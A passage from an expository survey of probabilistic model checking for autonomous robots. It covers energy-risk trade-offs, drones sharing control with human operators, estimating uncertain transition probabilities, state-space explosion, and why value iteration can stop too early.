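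Most of the 60% energy saving over the always-on schedule comes from finishing sooner. The localisation module itself uses only 16% of that schedule's energy. But when localisation is on, the robot's controller waits at each waypoint until the position estimate has settled, and the motors and computer keep drawing power during the wait. A robot that could localise without waiting would gain less from this kind of scheduling.

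The always-on schedule did better on a real planetary rover crossing a furnished meeting room, where it was on the frontier with a computed 100% chance of reaching the exit. A schedule with a 99% chance of reaching the exit and a 1% chance of collision used 24% less energy, and one with a 95.5% chance of reaching it used 32% less. With localisation off throughout, the rover would collide in 0.5% of runs but reach the exit in only 44%, so a designer who considered only collisions would wrongly judge this schedule almost perfect.

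Lahijanian and colleagues drove the rover under the always-on schedule and the 99% schedule. Under the 99% schedule, it localised at the start, continued on odometry, and switched localisation on again for the tight turns near the end. The drives show that the schedule can run on real hardware, but they don't confirm the 1% collision risk, which would take about 300 drives without a collision. In simulation, average results over 500 runs were within 3% of the computed values, but the simulations assumed the same noise as the model.

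The method can also compare designs. For another simulated robot, Lahijanian and colleagues considered two onboard computers, costing about $600 and $700. If the robot must reach its target with no computed risk of collision, it needs an average of 126 seconds with the cheaper computer and 119 with the more expensive one, so the cheaper computer meets a limit of 130 seconds but not one of 120. With a limit of 90 seconds, the more expensive computer allows a slightly higher chance of reaching the target, 94.3% against 93.8%. Only the cheaper one has a schedule with no computed collision risk at that limit, though the robot then reaches its target in only 88.7% of runs.

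### A drone that shares control with a person

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) studies a surveillance drone whose results depend partly on a human operator. The drone flies itself between waypoints on a road network. The operator steers the camera and can make the drone circle again if the picture is poor. At some waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses the next road. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. The objectives are to finish quickly and enter these zones as rarely as possible.

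In the first version of the model, the operator's behaviour is probabilistic. The chance of a good picture is 0.9 when the workload is low and 0.8 when it is high, and it falls by 30% once the operator has done ten camera tasks and grown tired. The operator's choice of road at each checkpoint also follows fixed probabilities. Only the drone's choices are left to be decided, so the model is an MDP, with about 60,000 states.

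For a mission to photograph three waypoints, the fastest strategy takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones an average of 0.75 times. Avoiding the zones entirely takes at least 1,040 time units because the drone has to fly a longer route. The operator's habits at checkpoints affected this trade-off more than their accuracy with the camera did, and fatigue seemed to matter least. Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they made up the parameters, guided by general trends in human-factors research. This ranking therefore applies only to their model, and other plausible parameters could change it.

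An operator may also do things that fixed probabilities can't describe, such as redirecting the drone in an emergency. In the second version, Feng and colleagues therefore modelled the drone and the operator as the two players of a **stochastic game**, an MDP in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. The drone's strategy has to meet the mission's requirements whatever the operator does.

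Planning for the worst-case operator gives a stronger guarantee but a much worse result. If the operator makes every choice at the checkpoints, the worst-case expected mission time is about 3,500 time units. On a longer mission, an operator with complete control could send the drone round the same loop forever. Real operators don't do this, so Feng and colleagues added a probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. As this probability falls, the drone needs more time to keep out of the restricted zones. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) deals with a similar problem, an operator who keeps asking for one more picture. It assumes that the operator is fair, meaning that an operator who faces the same choice again and again must eventually take each option.

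Feng and colleagues also suggest a compromise between fixed probabilities and complete freedom. The modeller specifies a range of possible habits, finds the one that hurts the mission most, and collects data to see whether operators behave that way. If they don't, the modeller can narrow the range and repeat the calculation. This seems the most useful way to model operators, because it directs measurement to the habits that affect the result.

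### Should a robot decide by tossing a coin?

Most points on a frontier require random choices, which seems odd for a single mission. Suppose the corridor robot chooses randomly at the start between the plans with three and four careful tries, with the odds set so that its overall crash risk is exactly 8%. Once it has chosen, the risk is either 8.7% or 7.1%. A safety officer who saw it choose the riskier plan could reasonably object that 8.7% is over the limit.

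The objection matters little for a fleet making thousands of deliveries, because the limit then applies to the overall crash rate, and the operator can use one plan for 58% of deliveries and the other for the rest. It is more serious for a single expensive mission, but the designer can choose a corner of the frontier instead. Etessami and colleagues point out that corners don't need randomisation, because each is the best result for some weighted sum of the objectives, and a non-random strategy can always achieve that.

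In the corridor, the best non-random plan within the 8% limit makes four careful tries and succeeds in 84.4% of runs, compared with 85.5% with randomisation. The gap can be larger in models whose corners are far apart. Good non-random strategies may also lie between corners and slightly below the frontier, where a search based on weighted sums can miss them.

### Averages can hide bad runs

Expected time and expected energy are averages, and two strategies with the same average can carry very different risks. The drone's 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones could mean one visit on each of three missions out of four, or three visits on one mission out of four. If a single visit is enough to lose the drone, the second pattern is much better.

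A battery raises the same problem. Suppose, as before, that a fast try in the corridor uses three units of charge and a careful one uses one. The plan with two careful tries then uses 3.8 units on average. But 7.4% of runs reach the fifth try, and those need 11 units. A robot with an eight-unit battery would run flat in all of those runs, even though it carries about twice the charge it needs on average.

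Forejt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system chooses once between behaving as required forever and collecting a reward forever. If it chooses the reward with a probability of one in a billion, its expected reward is infinite, yet it still behaves as required almost always. This strategy would satisfy a query with any lower limit on expected reward. They rule out such models before running the calculation.

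The remedy is to make avoiding the bad outcome a separate objective. In a study of a power manager for a disk drive, the same researchers minimised expected power use while allowing limits on both the average queue and the probability that a request waits longer than a given number of steps. A drone designer could limit the probability of entering any restricted zone, or of using more charge than the battery holds. This makes the calculation larger, as any budget does, and the designer has to think of the bad outcome in advance.

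### Who chooses the point?

Choosing a point on a frontier requires a separate judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Lahijanian and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. Feng and colleagues suggest that the operator could choose a point for each mission, and a program would then generate the corresponding flight plan.

The calculation does make the choice easier to examine, because every corner implies a range for how many deliveries a crash is equivalent to. For somebody who picks the plan with four careful tries, the range is 1.15 to 2.5. Picking the plan with two treats a crash as equivalent to less than a tenth of a delivery, which would be hard to defend if the robot shares the corridor with people. Such a figure may surprise the person who chose the plan, and it gives others something specific to dispute.

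The trade-off still leaves out who could be harmed. The company gains from an extra delivery, while a visitor who steps into the corridor bears part of the risk of a crash. If harm to visitors and damage to the robot need separate limits, the model has to count them separately, and people outside the design team may have to set the limits.

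## Where do the model's probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

The corridor robot's 2% chance of crashing on a careful try is invented. For a real robot, engineers have to get such numbers from tests of its parts, expert judgement, simulations or logs of earlier runs. None of these gives the exact value, and a small error in one probability can change whether the final result meets a safety limit.

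### Tests, experts, simulations and logs

Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, describe a robotic arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. The arm first has to take the coat from a peg, and its speed and success rate depend on the peg's position and the room's lighting. Calinescu and colleagues call such numbers external parameters, because no other part of the model determines them, and propose estimating them from preliminary tests of the arm. For instance, if three picks take 47, 92 and 61 seconds, the model uses a rate of one pick per 67 seconds.

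The model can have the right average pick time and still get the spread of times wrong. The picking model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which events happen at given rates instead of at numbered steps. It assumes that the chance of finishing in the next second is the same no matter how long the arm has been trying. With an average of 67 seconds, this implies that half of all picks take less than 47 seconds, but none of these three picks did. Three picks are far too few to reject the model, but an engineer with a hundred should compare their spread with the model's, because the task has a 90-second deadline and the average alone doesn't determine how many picks miss it.

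Their tool, ULTIMATE, links several models. One computes the chance of picking up the coat in time, another computes how accurately a camera system recognises whether the user is comfortable, and a third uses both results to find the way of dressing that is least likely to fail. Calinescu and colleagues checked properties of five systems, including a motion detector with smart lighting and two robots crossing a grid, in 0.03 to 3.1 seconds each on a laptop, so the calculation is quick to repeat when new data arrives. The case studies provide less evidence about whether the inputs are right. For the four systems other than the dressing robot, the external parameters listed are preset numbers, such as a 5% chance that a grid cell contains an obstacle. Each estimate also enters the next model as a single number, with no record of whether it is based on ten tests or ten thousand.

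Where there are no test results, modellers ask experts. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) argues that experts find it hard to give probabilities for individual transitions. Someone who has worked with a fruit-picking robot may know how often it completes its task, but not how often it fails at a particular stage. A range is easier to defend than a single value. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the safety standard IEC 61508, which assigns a safety function to level 1 if it fails between one in ten and one in a hundred times it is needed, and to level 2 if it fails between one in a hundred and one in a thousand times.

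Simulation can supply numbers for a system that doesn't exist yet. Simulating whole missions is slow, so Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, simulated single actions and put the results into a much simpler model of the mission. Their drone searches an arena for objects and carries each one to a deposit site. On the way it may drop an object, run low on battery or have to make an emergency landing. To find the time and battery charge needed to position the drone above an object, they simulated the manoeuvre in detail, including the camera, navigation and continuous flight. The mission model represents the manoeuvre as a single transition with that time and battery use.

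For a mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116 million states. The PRISM tool took about 8 minutes to build it and between 5 and 14 minutes to check each property, whereas 10,000 simulations of the full mission take more than two weeks. The computed probability of success was between 67.9% and 76.1%. This range comes from rounding. The times had to be whole numbers in PRISM, so Hoffmann and colleagues allowed both the whole number below and the one above, and computed the best and worst cases. The drone's choices don't add to the range, because a fixed rule selects its action in every state.

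Rounding alone therefore left an uncertainty of eight percentage points, and that range excludes any errors in the simulations of single actions. Two weeks of full simulation would have given the simulated drone's success rate to within about one point. Hoffmann and colleagues also had not yet proved that results for the simple model carry over to the detailed one.

The most direct source is a log of the system's own behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot has made 400 careful tries, of which 120 ended at the goal, 8 ended in a crash and 272 left it in the corridor. Dividing by 400 gives the probabilities 0.3, 0.02 and 0.68. A larger model needs separate counts for every action in every state, and the robot may have few records of the states closest to failure. The counts also describe the corridor as it was when the robot collected them, so counts from August, when half the staff were away,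 may be misleading in December.

### What the states leave out

The modeller has to choose the states before counting anything. The model's **abstraction** maps the system's detailed situations to this small set of states. Hoffmann and colleagues kept six facts about their drone: how many objects it still has to find, its position, where it interrupted its search, its current mode, the mission time and the battery charge. They left out wind, so their model's probabilities are the same on calm and gusty days.

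The Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the present one, fails if something outside the state affects the outcome and persists from one step to the next.

The dressing robot, for example, can't directly observe whether its user is comfortable. Suppose that comfort and discomfort are equally likely, and that an attempt at dressing succeeds with probability 0.9 if the user is comfortable and 0.3 otherwise. Then 60% of first attempts succeed on average. A modeller who leaves the user's comfort out of the state would use 0.6 for every attempt and calculate an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of success within two attempts.

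The correct figure is 75%. After a failed first attempt, the chance that the user is uncomfortable rises from 50% to 87.5%, so the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.375 instead of 0.6. Logging more first attempts would not correct the error, because 0.6 is already their correct average success rate. Comparing first and second attempts would reveal it, because if second attempts fail more often, the model's state is missing something that affects the outcome.

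Calinescu and colleagues include the user's condition in the state but hide it from the robot, which sees only the output of an imperfect classifier when it chooses whether to dress the user slowly or quickly. This makes the model a partially observable MDP, which is generally much harder to solve. If the robot can observe the missing variable, the modeller can add it to the state, though this makes the model larger.

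### How far an error spreads

Suppose the corridor model has the right states, and that the engineers trust the 0.3 chance of reaching the goal on a careful try. They know only that the crash chance is between 0.01 and 0.04. Any change in the crash chance comes out of the chance of another try. For a robot that is always careful and has five tries, the results are:

| Crash chance per try | Mission crash risk | Mission success |
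|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.02 | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| 0.03 | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| 0.04 | 10.3% | 77.2% |

An organisation with an 8% limit on crashes would accept the robot at one end of the range and reject it at the other, with the cutoff at a crash chance of about 3.06% per try. The success rate changes by less than five percentage points across the range, so the same data can be good enough for a claim about reliability but too poor for one about safety.

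The mission's crash risk equals the crash chance per try multiplied by the average number of tries, about 2.7 here. Long missions therefore magnify small errors much more. If a drone makes 1,000 moves and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fault, it fails on 9.5% of its missions. If the true chance is 3 in 10,000, which a short test could not distinguish from 1 in 10,000, it fails on 25.9%.

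A range from 0.01 to 0.04 isn't unusually wide. Eight crashes in 400 tries give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 3.9%. If 2% of tries continued to end in a crash, the engineers would need to log about 1,050 tries, including 21 crashes, to get the upper end below 3.06%.

### Planning for the worst case in a range

If the engineers can't narrow the range, they can put it into the model. An **interval model** gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) describes the analysis as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The robot chooses an action, and nature then picks actual probabilities that lie within the allowed ranges and add up to 1.

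This adds one operation to the usual backward recursion. At each step, the program ranks the possible next states from worst to best by the values it has already computed. It gives every state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the worst state, raising each state to its maximum until none is left.

Suppose the corridor robot's chance of reaching the goal is also uncertain, between 0.25 and 0.35, and the chance of another try is whatever is left. For crash risk, a crash is the worst outcome and reaching the goal is the best, so to find the highest risk the program sets the crash chance to 0.04, the goal chance to 0.25 and the chance of another try to 0.71. This gives a mission crash risk of 11.3%. The most favourable choices give 2.5%. The true risk lies between these two figures as long as the true probabilities lie within their ranges.

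A designer can also choose the strategy with the best worst case. Take the goal chance as 0.3 again, with a crash chance of up to 0.04. A careful robot that stops after two tries has a crash risk of at most 6.6%, and a third try raises the worst case to 8.4%. Under an 8% limit, the robot must stop after two tries and delivers about half of its parcels, compared with about 80% if it could use all five. It loses these deliveries because the crash chance isn't known more precisely, and the organisation can weigh that loss against the cost of logging another 650 tries.

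Interval models can be too pessimistic because they let the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind that helps it on one leg and hinders it on the other. It completes the outward leg on time with probability x and the return leg with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of completing both legs on time is x(1 − x), which is always between 24% and 25%. An interval model also allows the wind to hinder the drone on both legs or help it on both, so the computed range is 16% to 36%. Analysts often accept the wider range because accounting for the dependence makes the computation difficult. Badings notes that most problems become NP-hard when the ranges depend on one another, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

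The model also allows the probabilities to change over time. Badings explains that this doesn't change the worst case for queries without a deadline, but it can for queries with a limit on the number of steps. A worst-case bound on the probability of success within k actions may therefore be more conservative than necessary if the true probability is unknown but constant.

### Formulas instead of numbers

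A **parametric model** avoids the problem with the wind by giving the unknown probability a name and using the same name wherever it occurs. The model checker then returns a formula. For the always-careful robot with five tries and a crash chance of c per try, the mission's crash risk is

c × (1 − (0.7 − c)⁵) / (0.3 + c)

Anyone can put a new value of c into this formula without running the model checker again, or solve it for the value of c at which the risk reaches 8%. Gerasimou and Zhao report that extracting the formulas took between a few seconds and about eight minutes for the systems they studied, and each evaluation then took milliseconds. For some models and properties the formula is too complex to extract, so an analyst has to run the model checker separately for each set of values.

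A formula also shows how different quantities depend on the same unknowns. Gerasimou and Zhao's fruit-picking robot moves into position successfully with probability 0.9 and then tries to pick the fruit. The pick fails with probability x, after which the robot starts again with probability y or gives up. Its overall chance of success is

0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

and if each operation uses one unit of energy, the expected energy use is

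(1.9 + 0.9x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

The two formulas have the same denominator because both count the runs in which the robot starts again.

### Updating estimates as data arrives

Bayesian learning combines earlier knowledge with new observations. The earlier knowledge is the **prior**. For a transition probability, analysts usually describe it with a Beta distribution, which Gerasimou and Zhao specify by two numbers: a best guess p₀, and the number of observations n₀ that the guess is worth. If the event then happens m times in n tries, the new estimate is

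(n₀ × p₀ + m) / (n₀ + n)

This is an average of the guess and the observed frequency, weighted by n₀ and n. Suppose experts put the corridor robot's crash chance at 0.02, but it crashes on 8 of its next 200 careful tries, a rate of 4%. The conclusion depends on how much the experts' guess is worth:

| Weight of the guess | New crash estimate per try | Mission crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 10.3% |
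| 100 tries | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 tries | 2.3% | 6.2% |

With the heaviest prior, the robot stays within the 8% limit even though it has crashed at twice the expected rate. The table uses the same observations throughout, so readers of a Bayesian estimate need to know the prior's weight as well as its value.

The probability of an event that has never been observed is harder to estimate. If the robot has made 200 tries without a crash, the observed frequency is zero, and a model that uses it will give a crash risk of zero for missions of any length. But at 95% confidence, the data are compatible with a crash chance of up to 1.5% per try, or about 7% over five tries. A Bayesian estimate avoids the zero but depends heavily on the prior, because there is little data to correct it.

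### An underwater robot that updates its own model

Zhao and colleagues developed a method for both kinds of event and demonstrated it on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail harmlessly, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a harmless failure, the robot can try again or skip the chain, in which case somebody has to arrange another inspection. The robot should clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage to at most 5% and its expected energy use within what it has left.

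The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, so the unknowns are rates. Harmless failures are regular events, so the method estimates their rate with a version of the weighted average above. If experts expect a rate λ₀ and their opinion counts as much as t₀ hours of observation, the estimate after n failures in t hours is (t₀ × λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t). Experts rarely agree on exact values, so Zhao and colleagues allow a range for both λ₀ and t₀ and compute the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose the experts' rates range from 1 to 3 failures an hour, and their opinion counts as much as 5 to 20 hours of observation. If the robot then records 40 failures in 20 hours, the estimate lies between 1.5 and 2.5 failures an hour. After 400 failures in 200 hours, it lies between 1.9 and 2.1.

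Catastrophic damage needs a different treatment because the robot has never caused any, and so does the successful cleaning of a particular chain because it happens only once. For these events, Zhao and colleagues ask experts only how likely the rate is to fall within each of a few bands. Infinitely many priors fit such an answer. If the rate is λ, the chance of seeing no event in time t is e^(−λt). Each prior, combined with the evidence that no event occurred in that time, gives an estimate of the rate. The method takes the lowest and highest of these estimates as the range.

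For damage, the bands used in the simulation give a probability of about 88% to rates below roughly 1 in 100 million per unit of time and 10% to rates up to about ten times higher. The remaining 2% covers all higher rates and matters most early on. The least favourable prior puts this 2% at a rate of 1/t, where t is the time the robot has operated without damage. That rate is high enough to be dangerous but low enough to be consistent with no damage so far. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, this adds about 0.008/t to the upper end of the estimated range. After 1,000 units of time, that is 8 in a million, hundreds of times the rate that the experts thought most likely. The upper end falls as the robot operates longer without damage, but it never drops below the limit the experts set for the first band, because a permitted prior may put all of that band's probability at its limit.

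Before each cleaning attempt, the robot updates the ranges and computes the resulting ranges of risk and energy use for every remaining plan. In the published simulation, it had eight plans at the third chain, and all of them met the requirements. It chose the one that would clean the most chains, but its first attempt failed. Seven plans still met the requirements after that failure, and five did after the second. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that didn't need cleaning.

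The simulation shows how the method responds to unfavorable evidence, but it covers only one mission, so it can't show how often the computed ranges contain the true risk. A range includes every estimate the permitted priors lead to, and all of those priors may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested the estimator for regular events with a known true rate of 3. When the experts' range contained this rate, the estimates approached it. When the experts were wrong and their opinion carried a weight of 1,500 to 2,500 time units, the estimates needed many more observations to get close.

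### Working back from whole missions

Records of complete missions are often easier to obtain than opinions about individual transitions. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool, EPIK, uses such records to build priors. In their example, experts know from 200 earlier missions that the fruit-picking robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody has recorded its energy use.

The tool takes the formulas for success, time and energy, and turns each known figure into a distribution with the weight of 200 observations. A genetic algorithm then generates candidate distributions for the unknown transition probabilities, samples from them and evaluates the formulas on the samples. It keeps the candidates whose results come closest to the known distributions. Several may remain, because one may fit the success rate better and another the mission time. The analyst can put each of them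 into the energy formula and, to be cautious, choose the one with the highest energy use.

The analyst could learn little about energy use from the success rate alone. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time uses 2.0 units of energy on average if picks fail one time in nine and it never retries, but 4.8 units if picks fail five times in nine and it always retries. If the analyst also knows that the average time is 4.75 seconds, only one solution remains, in which picks fail 32% of the time, the robot retries after 81% of failures and the energy use is about 2.84 units. A model with more unknowns than measured quantities usually has many solutions. More missions of the same kind won't narrow them down, so measuring a new quantity is more useful.

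In a controlled test with one unknown probability, the estimates, averaged over 30 runs of the search, were within 0.004 of the true values. Gerasimou and Zhao calculated these true values from the same formulas, so the test shows that the search works but not that the formulas describe a real robot. The fit was worse with two or three unknown probabilities, and worse still when the experts' figures contradicted one another. A persistently poor fit can therefore indicate that the figures are inconsistent. Gerasimou and Zhao state that the results for unmeasured properties are sound only if the experts' figures are accurate and the model's structure is correct.

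### How close is a learned model to the truth?

Some methods guarantee that the computed probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. In the simplest, which needs no model, an analyst runs the whole mission n times and counts the successes. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to show that n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough for this guarantee. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs. A learned model is more flexible, because an analyst can use the same logged tries to evaluate other strategies and deadlines.

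The guarantee for a learned chain has to account for errors that build up over a run. Suppose that, in each state, the learned probabilities put at most a share τ of the total in the wrong place. Each step can then send at most a share τ of the runs to a wrong state, so the probability of success within k steps is wrong by at most k × τ. To keep this bound within 0.01, τ can be at most 0.002 for five steps and 0.00001 for 1,000 steps. The estimates for all the states also have to be within τ at the same time, so *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns chains from the behaviour of language-model agents, divides δ equally among the states.

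An MDP has many strategies to consider, so researchers usually learn it in a loop. They sample some runs, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and solve the interval model for the lowest and highest values. If the two values are more than ε apart, they collect more runs and repeat. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the proofs for most earlier versions of this loop are invalid, because each round computes its intervals at the full confidence level, as if it were the only round. Each new 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong. If an analyst checks after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

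Dividing the permitted 5% among the rounds is a sound remedy, but it makes the intervals wide. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however long the sampling continues. An analyst can therefore check the data at any time and stop as soon as the answer is precise enough. Their method, which also combines sampling and solving more efficiently, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

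Badings deals with probabilities that really vary, such as the effect of the weather on a drone. In one example, a drone carries a load across a valley with obstacles. The model's state includes the drone's position, the weather and the wind direction. Its 900 parameters describe how the weather changes and affects the flight. Badings drew 5,000 sets of parameters from a distribution, solved the model for each and counted how many gave the drone at least a 90% chance of reaching its target. With 99.9% confidence, at least 90.7% of weather conditions meet this standard if all are equally likely. If wind from one direction is twice as likely as from the others, the figure falls to about 77%. The number of samples needed for such a guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of parameters. But the guarantee applies only to weather from the distribution Badings sampled, so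 a change in climate or season would require a new guarantee.

### Failures that nobody put in the model

All of these methods estimate probabilities only for transitions already in the model. If the corridor model has no state for dropping the parcel, that event has probability zero in every formula and at both ends of every interval. Bayesian updating cannot account for a dropped parcel, except perhaps as an unexplained failure to reach the goal. Zhao and colleagues list the need for expertise in building the model's structure as a limitation of their method, and Calinescu and colleagues' tool also takes the structure of each model as given.

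Sampling can reveal a transition missing from the model if the robot takes it, but not seeing one is weak evidence that none is missing. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, or at least knows a minimum probability for any real transition. They point out that without such knowledge, no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen transition with a tiny probability, so guarantees are impossible in general for queries without a deadline. A robot that never stops working will eventually suffer any failure that has a constant chance of happening, however small. Step-bounded queries are less vulnerable, because a very rare transition can't add much to the risk within k actions.

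A partial remedy is to add a state called "other failure" and give it a probability range that starts at zero. If 400 careful tries have produced no failure of an unlisted kind, the upper end of the range at 95% confidence is about 0.75% per try, which raises the risk of a five-try mission by up to two percentage points. This figure holds only if future conditions resemble those of the 400 tries and somebody would have noticed such a failure. For example, if a visitor steps aside for the robot and falls after it has passed, the robot's log will still record a successful delivery.

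## How large a system can be checked, and how exact is the answer?

The corridor model has three states, and a laptop can handle models with millions. A model of a realistic mission can still be too large for any computer, because each extra fact it records multiplies the number of states. The answer may also be inexact even when every probability in the model is right, because the calculation for some queries has no natural stopping point.

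### How the states multiply

Suppose a drone searches a grid of 25 cells for a lost object. The model records the drone's position, its battery charge as one of 21 levels, and which cells it has already searched. Each cell is either searched or not, which gives 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million.

| What the model records | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Position | 25 |
| Position and battery | 525 |
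| Position, battery and searched cells | 17.6 billion |
| The same, with a second drone's position and battery | 9.2 trillion |

These are upper limits, since tools build only the states that a run can reach. But at 10 bytes per state, the single-drone model could need 176 gigabytes to store its states, not counting transitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the computation needed to check an MDP is polynomial in its size. But the size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

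Changing the model often helps more than using a bigger computer. If the drone always searches the cells in the same order, its progress is a single number from 0 to 25, and the model has at most 13,650 states. But the analyst can then no longer use the model to find a better search order.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly current tools build the full set of states. On a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes, Storm's standard engine built 202 of 204 benchmark models. That success rate is inflated because the comparison had already excluded 25 models that no tool could build in time or support. An experimental engine in another tool, Momba, split the work among 16 processor cores and was on average nine times as fast as its single-core version. The speedup helps, but adding four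 more cells to the drone's grid would multiply the combinations of searched cells by 16.

### Ways to shrink the model

**Symbolic storage** replaces the list of transitions with a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables in which any repeated part appears only once. The fruit-picking board game of Volk and colleagues has 44,954 transitions, but its diagram has only 946 nodes, because the rule for picking an apple is the same wherever the raven is. Kwiatkowska credits this technique with bringing quantitative verification into the mainstream around 2000, about fifteen years after the first algorithms. Models with less regularity save less, and their diagrams can be too large to be useful. In the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the Storm engine that starts from a decision diagram was worthwhile only for some large models, and it ran out of memory on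 four benchmarks.

**Symmetry** helps when a model contains interchangeable parts. If two identical drones swap places, the mission's chance of success stays the same, so the program can keep one of the two states. Bisimulation minimisation extends this idea to any states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. It doesn't change the answer to the query, though an analyst can no longer ask which of the two drones crashed. Minimisation reduced the board game's states by 95%. But finding the groups takes time. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) found that minimisation took more time than it saved on almost all of their 80 benchmarks.

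**Abstraction with refinement** also merges states that behave differently, then calculates how far off the answer could be. Suppose the drone's chance of success is 0.9 from one cell and 0.7 from another. If the program merges the cells, it can establish only that the chance is between 0.7 and 0.9. That is enough to confirm a requirement of 0.6, but to check a requirement of 0.8 the program has to split the cells again. One version treats the merged model as a game in which one player chooses the drone's actions and the other chooses which of the merged states the drone is in. The result is a range, and the program refines the model only where the range is too wide. In a bad case, it rebuilds most of the original model.

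**Checking components separately** avoids building the combined model. An analyst might first show that a drone's camera system detects an object with probability at least 0.95, however the planner uses it, and then check the planner assuming that guarantee holds. If each component has 10,000 states, the analyst checks two models of about that size instead of one with up to 100 million states. However, the analyst has to find a guarantee that holds in every situation the planner could create. A camera that performs badly only in rare situations will therefore have a weak guarantee, which makes the result for the whole drone pessimistic.

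A program can also leave out states that runs almost never enter. If a run stays within part of the model with probability at least 0.999, whatever the strategy, leaving out the rest changes the answer by at most 0.001. An error of that size is harmless when the analyst wants a success rate, but too large when estimating the probability of a failure that should happen once in a million missions.

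### When should the calculation stop?

A step-bounded query takes k rounds of the backward recursion, but a query about whether the robot *eventually* reaches its goal sets no limit on the number of rounds. The usual method, **value iteration**, stops when the values change by less than a small threshold, such as one in a million, between rounds.

This rule can stop far too early. Suppose a robot waits at a blocked door. Each second, the door opens with probability 0.00003, the robot breaks down with probability 0.00001, and otherwise the robot keeps waiting. The door is three times as likely to open as the robot is to break down, so the robot eventually gets through with probability 0.75. Value iteration starts from 0 and adds at most 0.00003 per round. After about 85,000 rounds, the change falls below one in a million, so the program stops and reports 0.725.

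If both events were a hundred times rarer, the true answer would still be 0.75. But the first round would change the value by only 0.0000003, so the program would stop there and report a probability of almost zero. A small change between rounds therefore doesn't show that the value is close to the answer.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports the same error in real tools. For a small MDP whose true answer was 0.75, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which threshold was small enough.

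The error can also lead to the wrong strategy. Hartmanns and colleagues constructed an MDP in which a player starts in the middle of a line, with a win at one end and a loss at the other. The player can jump, which gives an immediate 50% chance of winning, or walk. Each step of a walk after the first has a 50% chance of returning the player to the start. The best strategy is to walk, and to jump only when one step from losing. This strategy wins with probability 2/3, but with 20 steps on each side it takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. Value iteration returned 0.500, the probability of winning by always jumping.

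They designed this model to be difficult. On their 80 benchmarks, which include more realistic systems, plain value iteration was off by more than 0.1% of the true value five times in Storm and seven times in another tool, mcsta. It did much worse on 200 models from an application that monitors systems while they run. Those models contain many transitions back to the starting state, much like the model of the walking player.

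Other algorithms are exact in theory but can give wrong answers because computers normally round numbers. For example, all nine linear programming solvers tested with rounded arithmetic gave wrong answers once the player's line was long enough. Calculating with exact fractions removes the problem but is slow. The exact version of value iteration solved only 25 of the 80 benchmarks within 15 minutes.

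### Keeping a lower and an upper bound

**Interval iteration** runs the recursion twice, once from a starting value of 0 and once from 1. The first calculation approaches the answer from below and the second from above. For the robot at the door, the bounds after 85,000 rounds are 0.725 and 0.758, which are still too far apart, so the program continues. When the gap is less than two in a million, the midpoint is within one in a million of the true answer. Reaching that gap takes about 328,000 rounds, nearly four times as many as the unreliable rule takes.

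The upper bound can stay at its starting value of 1 if the robot can wait forever without risk, because the value of waiting is then the value of the state the robot is already in. Tools avoid this by first merging any group of states in which the robot can stay indefinitely.

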